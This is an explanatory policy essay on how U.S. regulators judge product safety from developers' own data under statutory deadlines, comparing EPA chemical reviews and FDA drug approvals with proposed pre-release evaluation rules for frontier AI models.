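# How regulators judge safety from developers' own data under statutory deadlines

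## How a safety decision on the developer's own data works

Before a company can sell a new drug, put a new type of airliner into service or manufacture a new industrial chemical in the United States, a government agency has to judge whether the product is safe enough. The agency seldom tests the product itself. It relies mainly on evidence from the developer, the company that makes the product (drug and chemical law also use the terms sponsor, applicant and submitter), and it often has a fixed time to decide. Regulators in these three fields have worked this way for decades. Governments are now building a similar system for the most capable AI models, though so far it is mostly voluntary.

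### One chemical and 90 days

Suppose a company has invented a solvent for cleaning metal parts. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main American law on industrial chemicals, it must send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a premanufacture notice at least 90 days before it starts production. EPA's *What Information Must be Submitted about New Chemical Substances?* lists the contents: the chemical's identity, planned volume, byproducts, uses, environmental releases, disposal and human exposure, and any health and environmental data the company already has. The 90 days start once EPA has found the notice complete, according to *New Chemicals Program* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which checks federal agencies for Congress. EPA staff then work out where the solvent would go if it escaped, how it might affect people and wildlife, and how much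 of it workers would breathe in or touch.

At the end, EPA must make one of the findings set out in the U.S. Code. If EPA finds that the solvent is "not likely to present an unreasonable risk", the company may begin production. If EPA finds that the solvent does present such a risk, it must limit or prohibit the solvent as much as needed to protect against that risk. If EPA has too little information to tell, it must issue an order restricting the solvent, and the company may produce the solvent only under the order's terms.

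Congress made four choices in writing these rules, and it could have made each of them differently.

The opening policy statement in U.S. Congress' *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1976) is that developing adequate information "should be the responsibility of" those who manufacture and process chemicals.

The law requires much less evidence than the policy suggests. The notice must include the health and environmental data that the company, its parent or its affiliates hold, and a description of any other data that the company knows of or could reasonably find. Unless EPA has already issued a testing requirement for the substance, the company need not run any new studies before it files. EPA can order new tests when it needs them for the review, but it must explain the need and normally begin with screening-level tests before it asks for more advanced ones. Where laboratory studies are missing,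 EPA can use predictive models, and it has warned companies that it may fill gaps in a notice with default values.

The time limit and the burden of proof were also choices. The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Under the present law, a gap in the evidence leads to restrictions, so uncertainty largely works against the company. The company does not have to prove the solvent safe, though. EPA has to make the finding, using the data the company already had and any that EPA can add. Drug law is stricter. The applicant must show that the drug is safe and that it works, and the drug stays off the market if the evidence falls short.

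### Notification, approval and three kinds of time limit

EPA used to bear more of the burden of proof in chemical law. The U.S. Code's *Manufacturing and processing notices* (2011), an older text of the same provision, required anyone who wanted to manufacture a new chemical to file a notice at least 90 days beforehand. If EPA took no action in that time, the company could start. This is a notification system, in which the developer may go ahead after a waiting period unless the regulator stops it. In an approval system, the developer must wait until the regulator permits the product, with or without conditions.

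In 2016, Congress changed the review of new chemicals from a notification system to something very close to an approval system. EPA's *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations under the Toxic Substances Control Act* states that EPA must make one of five determinations on each notice before the company may start manufacturing. If EPA misses the deadline, it refunds the company's fee but must still make a determination, and the company has to wait for it.

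The effect of a 90-day limit depends on what the law lets the developer do if the regulator has not decided when the time runs out. The old rule let the developer proceed if EPA had not decided by then, but the new rule does not, so the same 90 days put a different kind of pressure on the agency.

Time limits can come from a legislature or from an agreement with industry. EPA's 90 days are a statutory deadline. The agency can extend it for good cause by up to 90 more days in total, but it must publish its reasons, and a court can review the extension. An agreed goal date is less binding. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) negotiates such dates with the drug industry. Companies pay fees that help fund the reviews, and in return the FDA commits to finishing a set share of its reviews on time. A drug does not reach the market just because the FDA misses a goal date.

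A voluntary access window is weaker still. The developer lets the government examine a product for a limited time before release, and neither side has to do anything when the time is up. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 on advanced AI provides for such a window. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), developers may choose whether to give the government early access to certain models for up to 30 days.

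### Why regulators rely on developers

There are good reasons to let the seller supply the evidence on its own product, even though doing so can look careless.

The plainest reason for relying on the developer's data is cost. GAO reports that between the 2016 amendments and November 2024, EPA received 2,623 new chemical notices and almost as many requests for exemption from some of the notice requirements. To test all of these itself, an agency would need more laboratories and staff than any legislature has offered to fund. Another reason is access. Before production begins, the company may hold the only samples of its solvent, and it alone knows how much it plans to make, what byproducts the process leaves and which customers have shown interest. Its chemists may have spent years on the substance, while an EPA reviewer first learns of it from the notice.

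Another argument is that it is fair for the company to pay to find out whether its product is dangerous, because it will take the profits. If taxpayers paid, they would subsidise every speculative product a company submitted, and the company would have less reason to drop a doubtful one early. A developer that does its own safety work may also discover a hazard while it can still change the design.

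These reasons do not all support the same arrangement, however. The principle that the seller should pay supports charging fees, which could fund tests in a government or independent laboratory. The scarcity of samples supports requiring the company to supply some. Only the company's expertise and its knowledge of the product are reasons to let it choose and run the tests, and choosing them also gives it room to influence the results.

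### Why legislatures set deadlines

Congress addressed concerns about delay in the chemicals law at the start. EPA is to use its authority so as "not to impede unduly" technological innovation, while making sure that new chemicals pose no unreasonable risk.

The best argument for a deadline is that a late decision on a good product harms the people who would have used it. Patients go without a better drug, and workers keep breathing an old solvent while a less toxic one awaits review. Officials may face hearings and lawsuits if they clear a dangerous product, but if they delay a useful one for a year, they seldom hear from the people it would have helped, most of whom never learn that it existed. This gives a cautious agency an incentive to take longer than it should, and a deadline counteracts that incentive.

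Delay also ties up money. A company that has built a production line or hired staff must pay for them until it can sell, and a small firm with one product may not survive a wait of unknown length. Of the 19 manufacturers that GAO interviewed, 16 reported delays (EPA misses its 90-day deadline far more often than it meets it). Eleven reported damaged relations with clients or customers, ten reported financial effects, and six said that slow reviews gave existing chemicals an advantage over new ones. *EPA New Chemicals Program Stifling US Innovation*, from the American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, makes the same complaint based on a survey of members with about $97 billion in sales, nearly a fifth of the American total.

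This testimony comes from interested parties. GAO's sample of manufacturers was not representative, and GAO did not independently check everything they said, including what they said about financial effects. But the mechanism is believable whoever describes it. GAO itself accepts in *EPA’s New Chemicals Program Could Improve Safety If Better Managed* (2025) that delay could favour existing chemicals over potentially safer new ones, so slow review can itself be a safety problem.

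The argument supports setting a time limit, but it does not settle how long the limit should be or whether a developer should be free to go ahead when the regulator misses it.

### How the arrangement can fail

If the solvent described earlier slowly damaged the liver of anyone who breathed it at work for several years, EPA could still clear it in any of three ways.

The regulator might have too little time to read all the data closely. For example, a notice might contain a study with signs of liver damage, but the study is long and the reviewers have many other files open, so they read only the summary and miss the signs.

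Or the data might not show whether the solvent will harm people in the way they will actually use it. The company has sent in sound studies of skin irritation and of a single large dose, but neither tests the effect of inhaling small amounts for years. EPA can restrict a chemical when the information is insufficient, and it can order more tests, but someone at EPA first has to notice that the important study is missing.

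Or the adverse finding, a result showing that the solvent is more dangerous than the company claimed, might never reach EPA. The company may never have run a long inhalation study, because nobody required one and a bad result could have doomed the product. Or a laboratory at an affiliate may have run one, seen the damage and not reported it. The law treats these cases differently because a company that learns of relevant new data during the review must send it to EPA within ten days, but has nothing to report if the study was never run.

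More time would help the hurried reviewers. If a file lacks the right study, though, more time would help only if EPA used it to get the study done, and a chronic inhalation study takes far longer than 90 days. The length of the review alone therefore doesn't show how strict a regime is.

### AI models before release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) include systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. Pre-deployment evaluation tests, before release, whether such a model can help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, how it behaves when it acts on its own, and whether its safeguards hold. Developers do most of this testing themselves. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce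 Department, tests models for the government. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it and shifted its focus to standards and national security. The Next Web reported in 2026 that CAISI had fewer than 200 staff, had completed more than 40 evaluations and had agreements with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), was also founded in 2023 and likewise tests frontier models with the developers' agreement.

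Most of this review is voluntary, which limits any comparison with chemicals or drugs. Developers can withdraw from the CAISI agreements whenever they like, and CAISI has no power to delay or block a release. At the start of its executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". By early August, officials had finished the testing framework that the order called for, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, and participation remained optional. The government did in June force Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, but no federal law makes a government decision a condition of release. State legislatures have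 gone further than Congress, though AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

A voluntary review has no legal burden of proof or legal default outcome, because the developer is free to release the model throughout. CAISI also runs its own tests, often on versions from which the developer has removed the safety guardrails, whereas EPA mostly reads a file. But CAISI still depends on the developer for the model and for the time to study it. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use non-public information.

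The older regimes remain the best available evidence of what happens when a regulator depends on the company it is judging. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) looked for precedents in seven safety-critical fields, including drugs and experimental aircraft. They thought biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides were the most like AI in how fast, widely and irreversibly harm can spread. The legal gap may also narrow, because several bills in Congress would require evaluation before release, although none had become law by late November 2026, according to Tam, in *United States*.

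One of them would import the deadline too. 

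## What happens when the regulator's time runs out

Whether that would make AI testing any stricter depends on what the developer may do once the deadline passes. If the law lets the developer go ahead, a late review exposes the public to a product that nobody has finished checking. If the developer must wait, the delay hurts both the developer and the customers who wanted the product. American law uses both defaults, and Congress has tried each in turn for new chemicals.

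### Four American rules

| Product | Time limit | What the agency must do to stop it | If the agency has done nothing by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chemical, before 2016 | 90 days | Make a finding of risk and act on it | The company may start production |
| New chemical, since 2016 | 90 days | Nothing, because the chemical needs a finding to proceed | The company must wait |
| Drug about to enter human trials | 30 days | Order a "clinical hold" | The trial may begin |
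| Food-contact substance, such as a packaging coating | 120 days | Find that the company has not shown the use to be safe | The company may sell it |

The rules on drug trials and food-contact substances come from the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Like the old chemicals rule, they let the developer go ahead if the agency doesn't respond in time, but they are stricter because the FDA can block a product more easily than EPA could. The FDA can hold up a trial when the company's file contains too little information to judge the risk to volunteers, and it can object to a packaging coating when the company hasn't shown that the coating is safe. An FDA reviewer with a thin file and two days left can therefore stop the product without proving that it is dangerous. Under the old chemicals law, EPA had to determine that a chemical posed an unreasonable risk and take action against it, according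 to GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023).

The default also matters less where the agency can correct a mistake quickly. A first drug trial usually involves a few dozen volunteers under medical supervision, and the FDA can order a hold at any point after it begins. A solvent that has reached thousands of workshops is much harder to withdraw, so a harmful chemical that got through the old 90-day review was likely to stay in use for a long time. In December 2016 EPA began evaluating ten chemicals already on the market, and it concluded that all ten presented an unreasonable risk. By February 2023, GAO reported, EPA had proposed restrictions on only one of them, a type of asbestos, and had made none final.

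### New chemicals since 2016

EPA has rarely met the 90-day limit since Congress changed the default. It finished 7% of its premanufacture reviews within 90 days in 2017, 3% in 2018, 14% in 2019, 8% in 2020 and 6% in 2021. Between January and mid-May 2022 it finished 20 reviews, none of them on time. In each of these years more than half of the late reviews took over 180 days, which is longer than the law allows even with every extension. One in ten of the notices that EPA received in 2018 was still open in May 2022.

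GAO's data start in June 2016, so they can't be used for a fair comparison with the old system. The 66% on-time rate for 2016 covers only reviews that EPA began and finished in the last six months of the year, which leaves out the slow ones.

EPA told GAO that the main cause was a lack of staff and expertise. It said that before 2016 it made formal determinations on about 20% of submissions. Now it must make one on every notice, but its funding for chemicals work stayed roughly level for six years after the change. In fiscal year 2022, the office responsible for chemical reviews had the equivalent of 305 full-time staff and thought it needed 374. In June 2022, the New Chemicals Division had two people qualified to assess risks to human health.

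GAO accepted that EPA was short of staff but thought poor planning had contributed. EPA had no long-term plan for recruiting and keeping reviewers, and officials admitted that the hiring targets they had set in 2021 were already out of date. EPA replied that GAO was overstating the point and that Congress had not provided enough money. GAO's view has some support, since EPA's reorganisation in October 2020 permanently moved about 15% of the new-chemicals reviewers to work on existing chemicals. EPA wrote a workforce plan in 2024 but paused it after another reorganisation in October 2025, and in February 2026 GAO still listed its recommendation as partly addressed.

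EPA also blamed the companies for sending information late, which forces staff to redo the risk assessment, sometimes several times, and can add months. EPA based this on a study of 94 reviews, but it chose reviews that had needed such revisions. The study can therefore show why rework happens, but not how much of the total delay comes from rework.

The two industry groups that GAO interviewed said that delay keeps safer new chemicals off the market and hurts research spending. They also said that the loss of experienced staff had made EPA's decisions less consistent. An environmental group said that companies could speed up reviews by filing more complete notices. It objected to judging EPA by speed at all, because it saw thorough review as the purpose of the law.

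The new default may itself have slowed EPA somewhat, since an agency has less reason to hurry if products can't go to market when it misses a deadline. But EPA also reviews new microorganisms for commercial use under the same law and the same default, and each year from 2017 to 2021 it finished between 73% and 97% of those reviews within 90 days. There were only 13 to 40 of them a year, and EPA cleared nearly all without restrictions. This suggests that EPA falls behind when it has too many difficult decisions for its staff, rather than whenever the law makes companies wait. The same shortage now delays chemicals that the old rule would have let onto the market without a decision.

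The queue has some benefit. GAO's yearly counts add up to 1,201 premanufacture reviews completed by EPA from June 2016 to May 2022. EPA allowed 533 chemicals without restrictions and 655 with them, and it required 13 companies to produce more information before they could sell. It banned none outright. More than half of the reviews ended in some form of restriction. However, a restriction may reflect missing information rather than a known hazard, and EPA restricted some chemicals under the old law too.

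### The AI versions

No federal statute yet sets a deadline of this kind for AI models. The executive order of June 2026 and three sets of proposals differ widely on what should happen when the regulator's time runs out.

Under the executive order, nothing happens when the 30 days are up, because the review is voluntary. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. The shorter window limits what officials can learn from developers who choose to cooperate.

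OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the same day as the executive order, proposes a firmer rule, under which the most capable models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. The requirement would take effect only once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity. CAISI would test the model and its safeguards and recommend changes, but it would have no power "to approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself whether to release the model.

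The evaluation would have a statutory time limit, though OpenAI does not say how many days. If CAISI missed the deadline because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could release the model without penalty. The chemicals rule before 2016 was similar, except that EPA could stop a chemical if it acted in time.

There is a reasonable case for this. CAISI is a small office, and a developer has no control over how much money Congress gives it. If a late evaluation held up a release, an underfunded CAISI could keep finished models off the market for months without finding anything wrong with them. Because CAISI could not block a release anyway, the public loses only information when an evaluation is late. CAISI could still complete its tests after the release, and a developer that runs the model on its own servers could add safeguards or withdraw it. But if the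 developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), nobody can recall the copies.

The proposal rewards delay, because a developer gains if CAISI is short of staff or if the developer answers CAISI's questions slowly. OpenAI would itself be subject to the rule, so it has an interest in the lenient default. OpenAI also asks for more money and faster hiring at CAISI, which would reduce the problem, but only if Congress agreed.

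The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would be stricter. It would require every developer of an advanced AI system to take part in a testing programme run by the Department of Energy. The department could demand the system's code, training data and weights. Nobody could release a system without complying, and the fine for violations would be at least $1 million a day.

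The Senate bill sets no time limit for an evaluation. It requires a developer to take part and hand over what the department asks for before release, but does not mention passing a test. If a developer has supplied everything and the department has not finished, the developer could argue that it has complied and may go ahead with the release. The department could argue that taking part means staying until the tests are over, in which case the wait has no limit. A court might have to settle the question unless Congress adds a sentence to the bill that answers it.

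The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, contains statutory deadlines that apply to the government's restrictions on models. Developers would not need the government's permission to release a model, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict one that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model would materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

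The Secretary would start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. This order lapses at most 45 days after the developer receives it, so an order received on 1 March lapses by 15 April. To keep the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order by then, with a full written finding. If the developer has asked for an expedited hearing, the Secretary must also have ruled on that request, and the provisional order lapses seven days after the ruling if that is before the 45-day limit.

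The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in force, and cannot issue a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts have materially changed. Officials who missed the date because they needed 50 days to complete their finding could therefore lose the restriction and have no quick way to restore it, even if the danger had not changed.

A final order lapses after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts. Restricting a model for a year would take a provisional order, a final order and at least three renewals. The Secretary has to justify the order at the hearing, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office.

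These limits protect a developer from an official who suspends a model on weak evidence and then never reviews the decision. They also mean that a restriction can end because the government was slow or lost interest, even though no one has found the model safe. Like the deadline in OpenAI's proposal, this one favours the developer, but it applies only after officials have identified a grave danger.

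None of these proposals was law at the start of December 2026. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal had pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September. But House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before the election recess. Three other senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of an unsafe model, subject to challenge in court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that they had published no text by mid-September, so the bill's default was unknown.

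The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan is now rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. The changes they describe concern state laws, incident reports and audits of AI systems that help build other AI systems, not the emergency orders. Trahan released a summary on 19 November but not the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). On 2 December, Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, still described the states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation.

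### Two test teams and four models

A small example shows how much the default can matter. Suppose a government office has two test teams, and each needs 20 working days to evaluate a model. The law gives the office 21 working days, about as many as fall in a 30-day window. Four developers submit models on the same morning.

The teams finish the first two models on day 20, in time, but the one day left is too short to evaluate the other two. If the law lets developers go ahead when the office is late, the remaining two models come out after day 21 without an evaluation. If the law makes developers wait, the teams evaluate those models next and finish on day 40. The stricter default leads to two more evaluations but delays each of the two developers by 19 extra working days.

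Whether waiting for the test is worthwhile depends on the cost of delay and the damage the model could do. Suppose each day of delay costs the developer and its customers $5 million, so holding back one model for 19 days costs $95 million. If the model could do at most $1 billion of damage, waiting is worthwhile only if the test has more than a 9.5% chance of preventing it. If the possible damage is $100 billion, a 0.1% chance is enough. The test is less likely to prevent the damage if the office can only recommend changes rather than require them, because the developer may release the model anyway.

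The office in the example might not look understaffed. If four models arrive together every 40 working days, its two teams can test all four before the next batch. But if developers may release after day 21, half the models come out untested, and the teams have no pre-release testing to do in the second half of each period. They could test the remaining models late, which would help if the developer can still change or withdraw them. An office that must finish before a fixed date needs enough staff for its busiest month, rather than for its average workload.

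If five models arrive every 40 days, the strict default also begins to fail, because the teams fall one model further behind each period. After ten periods, about a year and a half, ten models are waiting, and a new arrival must wait 100 working days before anyone looks at it. EPA's backlog probably grew in a similar way. No choice of default can fix a lasting shortage of testers. With four teams instead of two, the original four models would all be ready on day 20, and the default would not matter.

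When there are too few testers, the office also has to choose which models to test. Testing them in order of arrival makes sense if every model must wait for its test before release, but much less sense if untested models can go on sale. In that case the office should test the most dangerous models first, and it needs enough information on the first day to identify them. Allowing untested models on sale also gives developers a reason to submit at busy times, when their models are most likely to go untested.

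### Extensions and stopped clocks

A legislature can soften a deadline by letting the agency extend it. In the example, 19 extra days for the two waiting models would give the same result as the strict default. But legislatures usually attach conditions to extensions, and EPA used its formal power to extend only once between 2016 and early 2023, because of a partial government shutdown.

EPA has instead relied on companies agreeing to suspend the 90-day clock, which its regulations allow. EPA officials told GAO that they had obtained such suspensions in almost all cases, and EPA therefore does not consider that it missed the deadline. When it checked its records from June 2016 to July 2022, it found 22 reviews that had run over without a suspension, 20 of them by a week or less. It attributed the overruns to data-entry errors.

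GAO finds that EPA is nearly always late, while EPA finds that it is nearly always on time, because they count days differently. GAO counts every calendar day from the arrival of the notice, including days when EPA was waiting for the company, which makes the agency look somewhat slower than it is. EPA leaves out any period that the company agreed to leave out, so it could take three years to review a chemical and still count as meeting a 90-day limit.

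Companies agree to suspensions because they cannot start production without a finding. If EPA had to decide on day 90 with too little information, the law would require it to restrict the chemical, so waiting is often better for the company. A company that could start production on day 91 would have much less reason to agree. Voluntary suspensions would therefore be a weak safeguard under OpenAI's proposal, where a developer that refused one could release its model once CAISI missed its deadline.

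A clock that stops automatically until the developer sends the missing data would work better there. Suppose one of the developers in the example takes 12 working days to give the testers a working version of its model. If the clock keeps running, the testers have nine days left for a 20-day evaluation, and under a lenient default the developer benefits from being slow. Stopping the clock would preserve the testers' full time. The problem is smaller under a strict default, because a slow developer mostly delays itself. OpenAI's blueprint does not address delays that the developer causes.

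The agency can also abuse its power to stop the clock. A team that has fallen behind can always ask another question to gain time. The law could limit this by letting the agency stop the clock only for specific information, restarting it on the day the information arrives, and requiring the agency to publish the total calendar days alongside its official count.

An agency that can neither extend its deadline nor stop the clock can still finish on time by testing less. The two teams could spend ten days on each of the four models and report all four evaluations on time. Every developer would be free to release on schedule, but each model would have had only half the testing it needed.

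## How deadlines affect the quality of drug approvals

Drug regulation provides the best data for testing whether an agency cuts its work to fit the time available. The FDA reviewed new drugs for decades without firm goal dates before agreeing to them in 1992, so researchers can compare how it worked before and after. They can also follow each drug for years after approval to see whether it proved more dangerous than the FDA had thought.

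### The bargain of 1992

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, the FDA accepted review goals in return for fees from drug companies. *Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review* (Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues, 2007) describes the terms. By 1997, the FDA was to act on 90% of standard applications within 12 months and 90% of applications for priority drugs, which promise a significant improvement over existing treatments, within six months. Congress renewed the programme in 1997, and the standard goal then fell in stages to ten months.

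Most of the research calls these agreed goals deadlines, although no law requires the FDA to meet them. The pressure to meet them is partly financial. The FDA's power to collect fees expires every five years, and Congress has linked renewal of that power to the agency's punctuality, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. In 2008, fees paid for about half of the $680 million the FDA spent reviewing new drugs.

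One late drug does not endanger that money. If 30 standard applications arrive in a year, the FDA can miss the date on three and still reach 90%. Daniel Carpenter, the Harvard political scientist who led much of the research on these goals, thinks the pressure over a single drug is mostly about reputation. He says in Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* that investors, financial analysts and patient groups start to weigh in as the date approaches, and that the FDA expects criticism if it is late.

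The goals are also pass or fail. Under a 12-month goal, an application still open in month 13 has already missed the deadline, so finishing it in month 14 rather than month 20 does not improve the FDA's score. Staff therefore have a strong reason to finish reviews in months 11 and 12 and much less reason to hurry afterwards. A target for the average review time would have kept some pressure on staff to finish late applications.

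The FDA is supposed to act on an application by the deadline, but it doesn't have to approve it. It can send the company a letter, now called a complete response letter, explaining why it won't approve the application as it stands, and the company can fix the problems and reapply. The FDA can also lawfully miss the date and keep working, so a reviewer with an unanswered safety question can always take longer. Janet Woodcock, who ran drug evaluation at the FDA in 2008, called the dates "guidelines", and a colleague had told managers that year that they could miss one if necessary.

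### Approvals before the goal date

Reviewers seem to have used that freedom less than they could have. *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) covers the approval times of new molecular entities (drugs with an active ingredient the FDA had not approved before) from 1950 to 2004. After 1992, approvals clustered in the two months before the goal date. A drug was 3.4 times as likely to be approved in those two months as at any other time in the review, and 2.7 times as likely as in the two months just after. There was no such cluster in the four decades before the law.

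The statistical method, a Cox proportional hazards model, estimates for each month the chance that the FDA approves a drug that is still waiting when the month starts. If 40 drugs are waiting at the start of month 12 and the FDA approves 20 of them during that month, the rate for that month is 50%, however many it approved earlier. The model then compares each month's rate with a baseline, holding other factors constant.

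*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) applied this method to 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. It adjusted for the number of staff at the FDA's drug centre, because the fees had also paid for more reviewers. For standard drugs, the approval rates as multiples of the baseline were:

| Month of review | Before the goals | 12-month goal (1993–1997) | 10-month goal (after 1997) |
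|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| 11 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 0.1 | 11.7 | 3.8 |
| 13 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 6.4 |
| 14 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The peak in approvals moved from month 12 to month 10 when the goal did, and nothing about the drugs themselves seems likely to have produced that shift. The pattern after 1997 is less clear, because month 13 is also high and the difference between month 10 and the two months after it is not statistically significant. Priority drugs show a similar peak around their six-month goal. Their approval rate rose eightfold between month 4 and month 6 and was almost twelve times lower by month 8, although it was still high in months 7 and 9.

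### Safety problems after approval

A cluster of approvals before a deadline does no harm by itself, since last-minute work can still be sound. The 2008 paper caused a dispute because it also reported that drugs approved in the busy two months before the deadline did worse once patients were taking them.

Carpenter and colleagues counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it left the market for safety reasons or later received a "black-box" warning, the strongest warning on a drug label. Of 313 drugs approved between 1993 and 2004, 97 were approved in the two months before the goal date, and 14 of those (14%) had such a problem, compared with seven of the other 216 (3%). The researchers also checked whether the drugs approved near the date had looked riskier from the start. These drugs were no more likely to have been reviewed by an outside advisory committee or to be the first of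 their kind, and the diseases they treated did not have higher hospitalisation rates.

The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the counts. Douglas Throckmorton, a senior official in its drug centre, said that the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the goal date, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. The share in Carpenter's data was less than a third. Different counting methods may explain part of this gap. Carpenter's team measured time from the first submission, so a drug the FDA sent back in month 12 and approved in month 20 is in the comparison group, even if month 20 was just before a new goal date.

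Carpenter published a correction in July 2008, along with his raw data and a 151-page memo. He admitted that his team had left out four or five black-box warnings, and said that the FDA's records had also missed "a whole bunch". KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the new figures through 2005. Severe problems affected 15% of the 88 drugs approved soon before their deadlines and 5% of the 226 others. Drugs approved close to the deadline still had a higher rate of severe problems, but the ratio between the two groups fell from more than four to about three.

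Those percentages represent roughly 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. If four of the 13 had been approved at some other time, the rates would be 11% and 7%, and few people would have noticed the difference. These small numbers matter a lot because the two sides were arguing about the dates and warnings of individual drugs.

The 2012 paper repeated the safety comparison with 337 drugs and more elaborate controls, including the disease each drug treats, its priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the company's past approvals. Drugs approved in the two months before the goal date had 3.3 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. They also had about 70% more safety alerts. They were somewhat more likely to lose a dosage form, such as one tablet strength, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

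The estimates are very imprecise. The paper's standard errors imply a 95% range of about 1.2 to 8.7 for the warnings and 1.5 to 32 for the withdrawals. A regulator could accept an increase at the bottom of either range, but not a 32-fold increase in withdrawals.

In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli say that the 2012 data contain several clear errors and that the analysis leaves out obvious differences between drugs. After they corrected the data and added their own controls, the relationship between deadlines and safety was "neither robust nor statistically significant". The FDA has an interest in that result, and Clark Nardinelli was the FDA economist who had also written the agency's letter about the 2008 paper, but this does not make their objections wrong. There are so few serious events that a handful of corrections and one or two extra controls can remove a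 real effect or a false one.

### Whether the goal date is to blame

The approval date depends partly on what reviewers find. Suppose three applications arrive together under a ten-month goal. The first is straightforward, and the FDA approves it in month seven. The second contains signs of liver damage, which reviewers investigate and judge acceptable, and the FDA approves it in month ten. The third contains signs of harm that reviewers cannot explain, so they send it back, the company runs another study, and the FDA approves the drug in month 20.

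If the second drug later needs a severe warning, the reviewers may have rushed. But that drug was also riskier than the first, and it was approved on less evidence than the third. Either explanation would produce the figures Carpenter's team found. The team controlled for characteristics of the drug, the disease and the company, but not for how worried the reviewers were.

Comparing drugs approved just before the deadline with drugs approved just after it doesn't isolate the deadline's effect on safety. A drug may miss the deadline because it has a problem, which would make the late group more dangerous and cause the study to understate the harm of rushing. Or reviewers may spend the extra weeks on a question that the company then answers well, which would make the late group safer. The study also covers only approved drugs, so it misses any patients who were protected because an approaching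 deadline led reviewers to reject doubtful applications they would otherwise have kept working on.

Drugs approved near the goal date could do worse because applications that take about a year are harder. To test this, Carpenter and colleagues compared these drugs with drugs approved at the same stage of review before 1992, when that stage had no special importance. If the difficulty of the applications were the whole explanation, the older drugs should have done just as badly, but the drugs approved under the goals did worse. This is better evidence than the comparison within the later period, though the goals may have changed which drugs finished at that stage, and doctors and regulators have become better at spotting side effects.

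There is also some evidence of how rushing could do damage. In a 2003 survey by the government's health inspector general, FDA staff complained of too little time to debate applications and of a "rush to finalize drug labels at the end of the process". The label tells doctors who should not take the drug and what to watch for, so a hurried label can make an otherwise sound approval dangerous. Some black-box warnings added later may cover risks that the first label should have included.

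Among drugs approved between 1986 and 2006, those reviewed under the goals were also less likely to have gone before an advisory committee, a group of outside experts whom the FDA consults on difficult drugs. Drugs approved just before the deadline were even less likely to have done so, but this further difference was significant in only one of two models. The FDA may have skipped meetings for lack of time, or these drugs may have seemed easier. The 2008 paper had interpreted the committee data in roughly the second way.

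Later work by other researchers found results similar to Carpenter's. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), by Nicholas Downing and colleagues, covered all 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. About a third had a safety event after approval, and the rate of events was 1.9 times as high for products approved near the deadline (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). The study included 123 events, far more than Carpenter's, but only three were withdrawals, according to Brennan (2017) in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*. The rest were 61 boxed warnings and 59 safety communications, some of which may reflect good monitoring more than a bad approval.

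Products that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the others, so speed alone can't be the problem. Easy applications probably finish early and turn out well, which supports the view that much of the pattern comes from the difficulty of the drug. Trouble may also arise when reviewers have to settle a hard question in the last few weeks before the deadline.

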